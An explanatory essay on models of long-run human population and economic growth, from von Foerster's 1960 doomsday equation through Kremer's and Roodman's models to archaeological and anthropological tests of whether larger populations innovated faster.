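# Modelling long-run human growth and what removing the population limit would do to technological progress

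## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Researchers who model long-run human growth try to explain how world population and production have changed over thousands of years. They usually measure production by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Over most of history, GWP grew faster as it grew larger. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) estimated that GWP in 2019 was $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. He estimated that the earliest doublings took millennia.

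A loop between people and ideas may account for this pattern. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the loop its popular form in an essay of April 2019, which the SSC Podcast (2019) carries as an audio reading. The argument has four steps:

1. Everyone can use the same idea at once. A larger population finds more ideas and all its members can use them, so technology improves faster.
2. For most of history, better technology led to more people and left income per person about where it was.
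3. Together these two facts make growth accelerate. More people find more ideas, ideas raise output, and output feeds more people.
4. The loop broke when extra output stopped producing extra people. Machines that do research could close it again, because output can pay for more machines.

Someone can accept that population drove progress for ten thousand years and still reject the forecast. They may doubt that machines can take over all of research, or suspect that growth slowed for some reason that has little to do with population.

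### Why more people might mean faster progress

Economists call a good non-rival if everyone can use it at once without using it up. Only one farmer can use a field at a time, but any number can use the same method of ploughing. Thomas Jefferson, whom Roodman quotes, compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another, because the second person gains a light without taking any from the first.

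Suppose one person in a million makes a useful invention each year. A world of ten million people then gets ten inventions a year, and a world of a billion gets a thousand, all of which everyone there can use. Wheat has to be divided among people, so if a hundred times as many farmers grow a hundred times as much wheat, each person's ration stays the same.

The example assumes that people are in contact, so inventions can spread, and that inventions don't become much harder to find as the easy ones run out. The need for contact is part of the reason Roodman begins his data well after the evolution of language. He concedes that inventions may be getting harder to find, since each improvement in computer chips costs more than the last, but adds that the world also has more to spend on the search than ever before.

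He shows the effect of technology on growth with a toy economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital (machines and buildings), skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double the labour, capital and skills. This is like building a second copy of the economy, and would double output by itself. They also double technology, which makes both copies twice as productive, so output quadruples to 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to reinvest. It raises each input, including technology, from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1 unit, output would have doubled each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4.

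The loop also requires that more output lead to more people. This happens under the Malthusian condition, in which extra output goes to supporting a larger population and income per person stays near subsistence. The condition is named after Thomas Malthus (1766–1834), who warned that population would outrun the food supply. Alexander pictures an island with enough coconuts for 100 people. However many children the islanders have, starvation brings their number back to 100. If they learn to grow twice as many coconuts, the population grows to 200, and each person is as poor as before.

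The condition ought to work in reverse too, and British history offers some support. Plague killed so many people after 1348 that the survivors could take over vacant land. In Alexander's reading of the records, income per person rose from about 1350 to 1450 as the population fell, then declined over the following century as the population recovered.

### Exponential, accelerating and hyperbolic growth

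Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts at a thousand or a billion. People often use "exponential" to mean "faster and faster", which is true of the yearly increase but not of the percentage rate.

In accelerating growth the percentage itself rises with size. A single equation covers both cases:

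growth rate = s × (size)^B

Here s is a constant and B is the scale exponent, meaning that the growth rate is proportional to size raised to the power B. When B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives accelerating growth. Hyperbolic growth is the special case in which B equals 1, so something twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

The table follows three quantities that all start at size 1 and grow at first by 1% a year.

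| Doubling | Exponential (B = 0) | Accelerating (B = 0.5) | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 69 years | 59 years | 50 years |
| From 2 to 4 | 69 years | 41 years | 25 years |
| From 4 to 8 | 69 years | 29 years | 12.5 years |
| From 8 to 16 | 69 years | 21 years | 6.25 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | never complete | 200 years | 100 years |

The last row comes from adding up the doubling times. In the hyperbolic column each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 50 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... never adds up to more than 100. Alexander gives an example with dates. A population of 100 million in the year 1 takes a thousand years to double, then 500, then 250, then 125. It reaches 1.6 billion in 1875, and infinitely many later doublings fit in before about the year 2000. The total can be finite even if the acceleration isn't hyperbolic. With B at 0.5, for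 example, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last.

A finite-time singularity is the date at which such an equation gives an infinite value. The curve passes every level before that date, whereas an exponential curve eventually passes any given level but is finite at every date.

No population or economy can be infinite, so something in the growth process must change before the date of the singularity, and the equation will then stop applying. Women cannot bear children at an unlimited rate, for example, and inventions take time to spread. Roodman compares this to classical physics, which works well until speeds approach that of light, when effects that physicists could safely neglect begin to matter. The equation does not specify what will change, or whether growth will become very fast first.

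### The doomsday equation of 1960

The best-known singularity of this kind comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*. Population biologists usually assumed that growth slows as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and space, and this is true of fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play that game better. If so, the population's growth rate would rise with its size.

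To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and discarded any that seemed to copy one another. They then found the curve that best fitted the estimates:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent 0.990 is so close to 1, the formula says, near enough, that world population equals 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The scale exponent B is 1 divided by 0.990, or 1.01, which makes the growth almost exactly hyperbolic. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. (The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own exponent gives 0.50.)

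The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average, a close fit for two thousand years of rough figures. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These errors are between a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the predictions are less impressive than they sound. If run backwards, the formula puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the start of the universe, as the three scientists cheerfully pointed out.

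In the formula, the population becomes infinite at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. The choice of Friday the 13th was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. He wanted to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble, and he called for a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would keep family size to a little over two children.

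The paper drew letters to *Science* in 1961, and the debate went on for decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1962 reply in which von Foerster and his colleagues distinguished projections from forecasts. It also lists Umpleby's own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", whose title suggests that the formula still seemed plausible a generation later.

The date of 13 November 2026 has now passed. The formula gives 2.79 billion people for the start of 1960, 6.88 billion for 2000 and 26.6 billion for 2020. The actual population reached 6 billion in 1999, 7 billion in 2011 and 8 billion in 2022, according to the official Turkish bulletin on which TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026) is based. The historian Alan MacEachern, whose account appears in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), finds that the actual population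 fell below the formula's figures around 1993.

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, based on the UN Population Division's 2024 projections, which are still the division's main set. The formula gives more than 470 billion for the same day. Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population would by then be doubling in less than six months.

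The formula fails even with its margin of five and a half years, which runs to 2032, because population left the curve more than thirty years before the predicted date. This happened without a peoplo-stat, as couples chose smaller families. The world average is now about 2.2 children per woman, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The formula did not include how many children people want, so it could not predict the change, however well it fit two thousand years of data.

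### Scott Alexander's version

Alexander's essay grew out of a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, whom he credits with most of its good ideas. Alexander labelled the essay "very speculative". He retells the story of 1960 and then moves from population to output. His chart shows the world economy's doubling time shrinking for thousands of years along a nearly straight line that points to the early 21st century. Around 1960 it stops shrinking.

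Alexander explains the change by what he takes to be the mechanism behind von Foerster's equation. Each person has some chance of making a discovery, so the number of people able to find ideas limits the speed of technological progress. This limit is the population bottleneck. Once richer families had fewer children, the limit stopped rising at an accelerating rate, and economic growth stopped accelerating too. This account is closer to the model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 than to the 1960 paper, which has no equation for discoveries, only the looser idea of a coalition against nature.

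Machines had already replaced a great deal of human labour by then, but Alexander argues that this did not make up for the missing people, because a tractor cannot invent anything. A society that turns its extra output into tractors gets more food from each worker but no more ideas. If AI could do research, society could turn that output directly into more researchers, without waiting for children to be born and grow up. Accelerating growth could then resume until something else limited it.

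The essay's evidence is much weaker than its reasoning. Alexander plotted doubling times against years before 2020, with both scales logarithmic, choosing 2020 for convenience. Hyperbolic growth forms a straight line on such a plot only if the chosen year is the year of the singularity. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recognised this and estimated the year from their data. When one of Alexander's readers redrew his chart with 2050 and 2100 in place of 2020, a straight line also passed close to the recent points, and the break around 1960 largely vanished. The reader also noticed that the chart left out the periods in which output fell.

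Alexander replied with a chart by Christiano that plots doubling time against the size of the economy, and said it showed the same pattern. The chart needs no reference year, so the complaint about 2020 doesn't apply to it. But plotting output against its own growth rate can't show whether population caused the break. Roodman also finds that growth in recent decades has been slower than the earlier record would suggest, but thinks it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so.

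To test the argument, a modeller has to write the loop as equations, check that larger populations did innovate faster, and fit the equations to the historical record, checking whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps. The modeller also has to explain the slowdown. These steps should come before replacing people with machines in the equations, looking for whatever would limit growth next, and making a forecast that events could prove wrong.

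## Writing the loop between people and ideas as equations

The demographer Ronald Lee wrote the loop as a pair of equations in 1988, and Michael Kremer adapted them in 1993. Both men treat the world as a single economy with a fixed amount of land.

Lee and Kremer disagree about why population matters. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), finds this hard to reconcile with history. If need drives invention, people should have invented less as they grew richer, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together. He thinks the greater number of potential inventors in a larger population is enough to explain the effect.

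Lee's equations also let growth accelerate without reaching a singularity. As Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Lee made growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. In a simplified case, each doubling then adds the same amount to the growth rate. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take about 50, 33, 25 and 20, and the sum of this series is infinite. In Kremer's version, each doubling multiplies the growth rate, so growth does reach a singularity.

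### From fixed land to accelerating growth

Kremer starts with an equation for output:

Y = A × P^(1−γ) × T^γ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is population and T is land. The exponent γ (gamma) is the share of production due to inputs that nobody can increase, here land. With γ at 1/3, doubling the number of people on the same land raises output by 59%, so income per person falls by about a fifth. Kremer considers a third a generous estimate. Landlords who take part of the crop as rent usually get less than half, and even very poor economies do some work other than farming.

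Because the amount of land never changes, Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing output by population gives

income per person = A / P^γ

Under the Malthusian condition, income per person stays at some level ȳ. Setting income equal to ȳ gives the population that a given technology can support:

P = (A / ȳ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1/3, doubling the level of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people. Eight times as many people would produce only four times as much with the old technology, but the better technology doubles that. Output therefore also rises eightfold, and output per person stays the same. The growth rate of population is 1/γ times that of technology, or three times in this case.

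Kremer then needs an equation for technology. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and that an invention improves technology by a percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

growth rate of A = k × P

where k stands for inventiveness per person. Since population grows 1/γ times as fast as technology,

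growth rate of P = (k/γ) × P

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with B equal to 1. Suppose that 100 million people improve technology by 0.01% a year and that γ is 1/3. Population then grows by 0.03% a year. Once there are 200 million people, technology improves by 0.02% a year and population grows by 0.06%. If technology had improved by 0.01% a year regardless of the number of people, population would have grown exponentially.

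The equation applies to everyone who can share inventions, so it doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer or more inventive than less populous ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people. For his test, he compares regions that had no contact with one another.

Poverty may also make people less inventive, which could explain why some crowded countries have produced little research. If a population grows for some reason other than better technology, such as people wanting more children, income per person falls. With γ at 1/3, total research would also fall if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. This makes no difference in the long run of Kremer's model, because population grows only in response to better technology and income per person stays the same.

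The simple model also assumes that population adjusts instantly, which no real population can do. When Kremer lets it adjust at a limited speed, income rises slowly, because faster technological progress requires faster population growth to cancel it out, and population grows faster only when people are somewhat better off. Eventually population growth can't keep up, so the loop tends to end the Malthusian condition it depends on. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and with γ at 1/3 even that rate would cancel only 0.7% a year of technological progress.

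### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's equation for technology contains a strong assumption. A million people must improve technology by the same percentage whether they start from the plough or from the computer. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general idea production function, the equation that gives new technology from the number of researchers and the technology already known. Kremer adopts it:

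new technology each year = k × P^λ × A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. When φ is 1, a given number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year, as in the simple model. When φ is 0, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a falling percentage of a growing total. When φ is negative, even the absolute amount falls as technology grows.

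The exponent λ (lambda) describes how research output rises with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, output rises in proportion to that number. Duplicated work would bring λ below 1. Specialisation and contact between researchers could raise it above 1, as the economist Simon Kuznets argued, citing the concentration of innovation in cities.

Dividing the equation by A turns it into a growth rate:

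growth rate of A = k × P^λ / A^(1−φ)

Under the Malthusian condition, A is proportional to P^γ, so A^(1−φ) is proportional to P^(γ(1−φ)). Substituting this leaves population as the only variable, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to P^(λ − γ(1−φ)). Population grows 1/γ times as fast as technology, so its growth rate has the same exponent:

B = λ − γ(1 − φ)

In the formula, better technology makes each further percentage of improvement harder to find, but it also supports more people to look for it. The table sets λ at 1 and shows what happens when technology doubles. It uses two values of γ, a generous one-third and the 0.1 that Kremer tries once he adds capital to the model. The lowest value of φ, −2.1, comes from a study of modern American research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

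| φ | Researchers needed to keep up the same percentage growth after technology doubles | B if γ = 1/3 (8 times as many people) | B if γ = 0.1 (1,024 times as many people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same number | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 times as many | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −2.1 | 8.6 times as many | −0.03 | 0.69 |

With φ at 0 and γ at 1/3, when technology doubles, keeping growth at the same rate takes twice as many researchers, but their number rises eightfold. Growth therefore accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. With φ at −2.1, it takes 8.6 times as many researchers, slightly more than the eightfold rise provides, so growth slows, though only by about 2% each time population doubles. If land matters much less, growth can accelerate substantially with the same φ.

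So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can't refute the loop without an estimate of γ, which measures how much fixed inputs hold production back, and the conclusion depends heavily on that estimate. In the population figures Kremer uses, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 900 million in 1800. If γ is 1/3, supporting the larger population required technology about six times as good. If γ is 0.1, it required technology only 1.7 times as good, which seems a small gain for farming, metalworking and writing combined. But nobody has a direct measure of technology over that period.

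The population record cannot separate φ from λ either, because many pairs of values give the same B. In an extreme case, if λ were 0 and φ were 4, technological progress would depend only on existing technology and not on the number of people, yet population growth would still be proportional to population when γ is 1/3. Kremer rejects this case because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and with φ at 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold. He argues more generally that φ cannot exceed 1, because growth would then have sped up during the 20th century much more than it did.

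Kremer also solves for both exponents, as the economist Robert Lucas suggested. This requires a second equation, which he takes from the modern period, when population no longer responds to output in the Malthusian way. If population grows at a steady rate n, technological growth settles at λn/(1 − φ), because the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. He assumes technological growth of 2% a year, population growth of 1%, a γ of 1/3 and a historical B of 1. The two equations give φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2.

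These values depend heavily on B, which Roodman's later fit to world output puts at about 0.55. That figure gives φ = 0.67 and λ = 0.66. If B is that low, Kremer's conclusion that research must rise at least in proportion to population no longer follows. Bloom's estimate of φ, −2.1, also fits badly with Kremer's calculation. With γ at 1/3, a B of 1 would then require a λ of about 2, so twice as many researchers would have to find four times as much.

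### Letting output feed every input

People are not the only thing that output pays for. It also pays for machines, schools and laboratories. Roodman extends the model to four changing inputs, with natural resources fixed:

Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3 × R^0.1

K is capital, H is human capital (skills and education) and R is natural resources, so γ is 0.1. Each year, society reinvests part of its output in each of the four changing inputs and loses part of each input as machines rust, people die and techniques are occasionally forgotten. Research now depends on how much output a society spends on it, so a rich society can do more research than a poor one of the same size.

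The toy economy in which output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 is a simpler version, with no fixed resources and nothing that wears out. The exponents on labour, capital and skills add up to 1, and technology has a separate exponent of 1. The four inputs are always equal, so output is the square of their common level. Reinvesting 36 units raises each input from 6 to 42, and the next generation's output is 1,764.

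When the model includes wear, the starting point also matters. Roodman runs his full model twice from the Stone Age, with a population of 1 unit and much smaller amounts of the other inputs. When those inputs start at 0.03107, wear outpaces reinvestment and the economy declines into a poverty trap. When they start at 0.03117, the economy barely changes for a long time and then explodes around 1800. He chose the second figure to produce that date, so the date is not evidence for the model. The runs do suggest that an economy can look static for thousands of years while the conditions for very fast growth are already present.

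Neither run settles into steady growth, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose every input did grow at a constant rate. Output pays for capital, so capital can keep a constant growth rate only if output grows at that same rate. Call this rate G, and suppose that people and skills grow at G as well. (In Roodman's version, better technology makes reinvestment slightly more effective for skills and slightly less so for people, but the two effects cancel out.) If technology grows at rate a, the output equation gives

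G = a + 0.9G, so G = 10a

The equation for technology gives another relation. Spending on research has to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which means

G = (1 − φ)a

Both can be true of a growing economy only if 1 − φ is exactly 10, which means φ is −9. If φ is higher, growth accelerates once the economy has escaped the poverty trap, and if φ is lower, growth dies away.

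Roodman regards −9 as far outside the plausible range. Even the American evidence gives only −2.1, or −3.0 when he measures research spending as his equation requires. He concludes that an economy of this kind is unstable under reasonable assumptions. But the threshold is −9 only because he gives natural resources a small weight of 0.1. For a weight of γ, the threshold is 1 − 1/γ, which is also where Kremer's B reaches zero when λ is 1. If γ is 1/3, the threshold is −2, and both American figures fall below it. The instability result is therefore less secure if land mattered as much as Kremer's generous estimate allows.

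### Where steady growth comes from

Economists have built many models in which growth is steady. The best known is Robert Solow's, from the 1950s, which fits the fairly constant growth of rich countries since the 19th century. In Solow's model, output adds to the stock of capital, but the modeller sets the growth rates of labour and technology from outside.

Roodman's equation can illustrate the effect. Suppose that population and technology each grow by 1% a year for outside reasons, while output still feeds capital and skills. Capital and skills then settle at the growth rate of output, and

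G = 1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.6G, so G = 3.25%

This calculation doesn't include the size of the economy or the share of output that people save. Saving more would raise growth for a while and leave the economy permanently richer, but the growth rate would return to 3.25%. Doubling both outside rates would double G. G is steady only because the modeller assumed that those two rates are steady. Jones's rate of λn/(1 − φ) is likewise steady because n comes from outside the model.

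In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) found the same practice in forecasts of GWP to 2100. Most of the papers he examined assumed that technology would improve at a constant percentage rate, and all took the future labour force from outside the model, often from UN projections. Their forecasts of steady growth are reasonable if those assumptions are, but the models don't provide independent evidence that growth will be steady.

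Solow had good reasons to leave these links out. He wanted to explain a few decades of growth in industrial countries, where population no longer rose and fell with the harvest, and he had no convincing theory of what sets the pace of invention. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (Solow, 1994), he points out that technological progress can come from outside a model without being constant, and that nobody meant to deny that research uses resources. The case for leaving the links out is much weaker over ten thousand years, because the number of people clearly did depend on how much food they could grow.

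Davidson sums up the condition for accelerating growth as increasing returns to accumulable inputs, which are those a society can increase by investing output. Roodman's mathematics lets us check this by adding up the exponents of the ordinary inputs that output feeds, plus 1/(1 − φ) if output also feeds technology. Growth can accelerate if the total is above 1. The table applies this test to Roodman's equation, leaving aside the small effects of technology on reinvestment in people and skills.

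| Inputs that output feeds | γ | φ | Total | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, skills, people, technology | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.57 | Accelerates |
| Capital, skills, people, technology | 0.1 | −3.0 | 1.15 | Accelerates |
| Capital, skills, people, technology | 1/3 | −3.0 | 0.92 | Dies away |
| Capital, skills, technology | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.27 | Accelerates |
| Capital, skills, technology | 0.1 | −3.0 | 0.85 | Steady, if population grows steadily |
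| Capital, skills | 0.1 | none | 0.60 | Steady, if population and technology grow steadily |

A modeller who chooses a row decides which inputs respond to output, how much harder ideas become to find, and how much weight fixed inputs carry. These decisions largely determine the forecast before the modeller looks at any data. Roodman uses −0.5 for φ in his illustration, following a model of Jones's. At that value growth accelerates even if population stops responding to output, whereas at −3.0 acceleration depends on population's response. People who agree that ideas are getting harder to find can therefore still disagree about whether growth should accelerate, because they assume different values of φ.

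### Solow's objection to infinite output

By the 1980s some economists were building models in which output adds to a broad stock of "capital" that may include skills and even knowledge. Solow objected that these models gave steady growth only if doubling this stock exactly doubled output. With a smaller increase in output, growth faded, and with a larger one, output became infinite within a finite and possibly short time.

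In Solow's example, output is proportional to capital raised to the power 1.05. A 20% increase in capital then raises output by just over 21%, and economists might not detect this difference from exact proportion in data. Yet if a country such as France or Germany invests a tenth of its output and has capital worth about one year's output, its output becomes infinite in about 200 years.

The 200 years follow from the equation for accelerating growth, which puts the singularity 1/(B × the current growth rate) years away. Here B is 0.05 and capital starts by growing at 10% a year, which gives 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200. If capital were worth three years' output, it would grow more slowly at first and the singularity would be 600 years away. Solow warned against taking any such date literally. He complained that a theory of steady growth should not depend on a number being exactly right, since nobody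 could expect that kind of luck.

Roodman agrees that the exact balance is implausible, and his threshold of −9 is another example of such a balance. Solow saw this fragility as a reason to abandon these models, but Roodman suspects that the real economy may be unstable too. Solow's model avoids the problem only by holding the outside growth rates steady. This assumption is sound for a century in which they were steady, but it gives no reason to expect them to stay that way.

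Roodman replies that the infinity comes partly from calculus, which treats growth as an endless series of infinitely small steps, each of which affects the whole economy at once. In reality, inventions take time to spread and factories take time to build. He suggests that the approximation may do little harm when the economy grows by 1% a year, but may do more when it grows by 1% an hour. If a computer works through the same model in steps of fixed length, output is finite after every step, and the run ends only when the numbers become too large for the machine to store. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports that another model of hyperbolic growth also has a singularity in its continuous version but not in its step-by-step version.

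The reply removes the infinity, but growth is still very fast. The toy economy advances a whole generation at a time, which is a long delay, yet its output still rises from 1,764 to about 3.3 million and then to more than 10 trillion. Roodman accepts this and says output would still become "stupendously big". To keep growth within ordinary bounds, a modeller would have to add something else, such as a resource that runs out, or show that B was never above zero.

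## Testing whether larger populations innovated faster

For most of history, world population grew faster as it became larger, as Kremer's model predicts. But institutions, education or contact between societies may have improved over the same millennia and produced a similar curve, so the match alone doesn't show that larger populations sped up progress. A better test would compare places that started out alike, had different numbers of people and couldn't learn from one another.

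### Regions that rising seas cut off

Kremer used the end of the last ice age as a rough test of whether larger populations innovated faster. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, which almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumes that every region began with the same population density, so larger regions had more people. If more people find more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

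| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without those tools |
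| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 | The inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off |

The regions rank in exactly the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Britain is a weaker example because it was never completely isolated. It lost its land bridge around 5500 BCE and fell behind the continent until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE.

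The odds of 1 in 24 are less convincing than they seem, because the regions differed in much more than size. With so few cases, any other advantage that happened to increase with land area would produce the same ranking. The population densities are also weaker evidence than the technology. Most come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who let a region's level of culture influence their population estimates, as Collins points out in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*.

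Kremer also tried to predict the densities. He chose the level of inventiveness that gives the right figure for the Old World, then calculated the others. The model predicts 0.031 people per square kilometre in Tasmania and 0.034 in Australia, close to the starting density of 0.031. These predictions are roughly right. When growth is hyperbolic, small populations hardly grow for thousands of years, which explains how Australia could have a hundred times Tasmania's land but a similar density.

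The model fits the Americas badly, predicting a density of 0.056 when the actual figure was more than six times as high. The inventiveness Kremer has to assume for the Old World would also make its population grow by about 1.4% a year in 1500, but in his data world population grew by 0.25%. Part of the error may come from the starting assumptions. If the world began with 10 million people rather than 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2. The evidence therefore supports the model's ranking of the regions more than its magnitudes.

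### Geography and climate as alternatives

Eurasia had more plants and animals suited to farming than the other regions, which could explain its lead without any effect of population. Birchenall's preliminary draft *Population and Technology* (2007) therefore compares the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa. Both stretch from north to south across the Equator, and both had few species that people could farm. According to Birchenall, Africa had more people and faster population growth than the Americas, but no large cities when Europeans arrived. The Americas had Teotihuacán, in Mexico, which was among the ten largest cities in the world in the year 400.

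Birchenall also uses genetic diversity to estimate populations before farming, because larger populations accumulate more mutations. One such estimate puts 73% of people in Africa, yet he finds that farming began later there than anywhere else. He acknowledges that some of Africa's diversity may reflect its population's age rather than its size, because older populations also accumulate more mutations. Kremer's model also depends on the number of people in contact, so a large population scattered across a continent may behave like many small ones.

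Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, argue that changes in climate set off the main advances before farming. They review archaeological studies of regions including western Europe, Australia and Peru. Population within a region often stayed level for thousands of years, or rose and fell with the climate. In their model, foragers become expert at gathering the foods they already use but learn nothing about the rest. A better climate raises the population until some people have to try new foods. They learn to harvest these efficiently, and progress stops once they have mastered them.

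In this account, population growth still comes before better technology, but the climate has to start that growth. The model explains long stagnation more naturally than a continuous loop does. Even so, the growth from Kremer's loop would have been too slow for archaeologists to detect. His main estimate implies that a population of 4 million grows by about 0.002% a year, or 2% in a thousand years.

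### Comparing the tools of small societies

Anthropologists have compared many more cases by studying small societies. In 2004 Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which a population can become too small to keep its technology. Each young person copies the most skilled adult and usually does a little worse, but occasionally better. In a large population, somebody will probably match or surpass the expert, and the next generation can copy that person. In a small population perhaps nobody will, so the skill gradually declines. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians stopped making bone tools after the sea isolated them.

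Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and when the model allows only parental teaching, population size has no effect. Bone points are also the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easier to make than the woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians made afterwards.

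This is a serious objection to Henrich's account of lost skills, but it weakens Kremer's comparison less, because Kremer needs to show only that technology progressed more slowly in Tasmania. The absence of boomerangs and spear-throwers there supports his case even if Tasmanians never had them.

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and the parts of each tool. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a baited crab trap has 16. The larger populations generally had more tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 types of tool, and Malekula, in present-day Vanuatu, had 13.

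*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle et al., 2013) found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding societies around the world. On logarithmic scales, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for rainfall and temperature. But an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer societies by Collard's team found no effect of population. In those societies, tools varied with the environment, perhaps because people who risk running out of food need more specialised equipment.

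Kline and Boyd had dismissed such negative results because the studies had no data on contact between groups, and a small group can also use ideas from neighbours it trades with. Collard and colleagues reply that their farming study also lacked data on contact and still found an effect. They suggest that population may matter only above a certain size, perhaps around 12,000 people, the size of their largest hunter-gatherer group. If so, the loop may have been weak until farming allowed larger societies.

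In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population alongside another possible cause. Only two of them, Kline and Boyd's study of Oceania and one of small farming societies, found an effect of population, and Read disputes Kline and Boyd's result in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes a laboratory experiment with paper planes that also went against the hypothesis. When participants could learn from one earlier maker, their planes flew farther over successive "generations". There was no such improvement among those who could learn from two or four makers, possibly because they had too much to remember. But one person learning from a few makers is a poor model of a society in which millions of people can divide up the work of remembering.

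Even the positive results don't establish that larger populations caused better technology, because better tools can also feed more people. Under the Malthusian condition, societies with better technology would have larger populations even if the extra people invented nothing. Kremer's comparison avoids this problem by starting from land area, which technology doesn't change. The toolkit studies also count the tools people had accumulated, while the loop is about how fast people invented new ones.

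### How much of the increase came from population

Charles Jones, whose idea production function Kremer adopted, used a simulation to separate population from other influences. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, adds one variable to that function, the share of output that society pays to inventors. He treats it as a measure of property rights, broadly defined. Patents, prizes and patrons could all raise it, as could any law that lets inventors keep what they earn. Workers in the model move into research until it pays as well as other work, so the share of output paid to inventors equals the share of workers looking for ideas. This gives

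new ideas each year = δ × (share in research × labour force)^λ × A^φ

where δ is a constant. Jones sets λ at 3/4, to allow for duplicated research, and φ at 1/2. He then works backwards. For each period he finds the share that makes the simulated population match the historical estimates. Between the period from 25,000 to 10,000 BCE and the 20th century, the number of new ideas each year rises about 110,000-fold. The increase is the product of three factors:

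- 108 from a larger population
- 4 from earlier knowledge, which makes new ideas easier to find
- 245 from a larger share of output going to inventors, which rises from 0.003% to 5%

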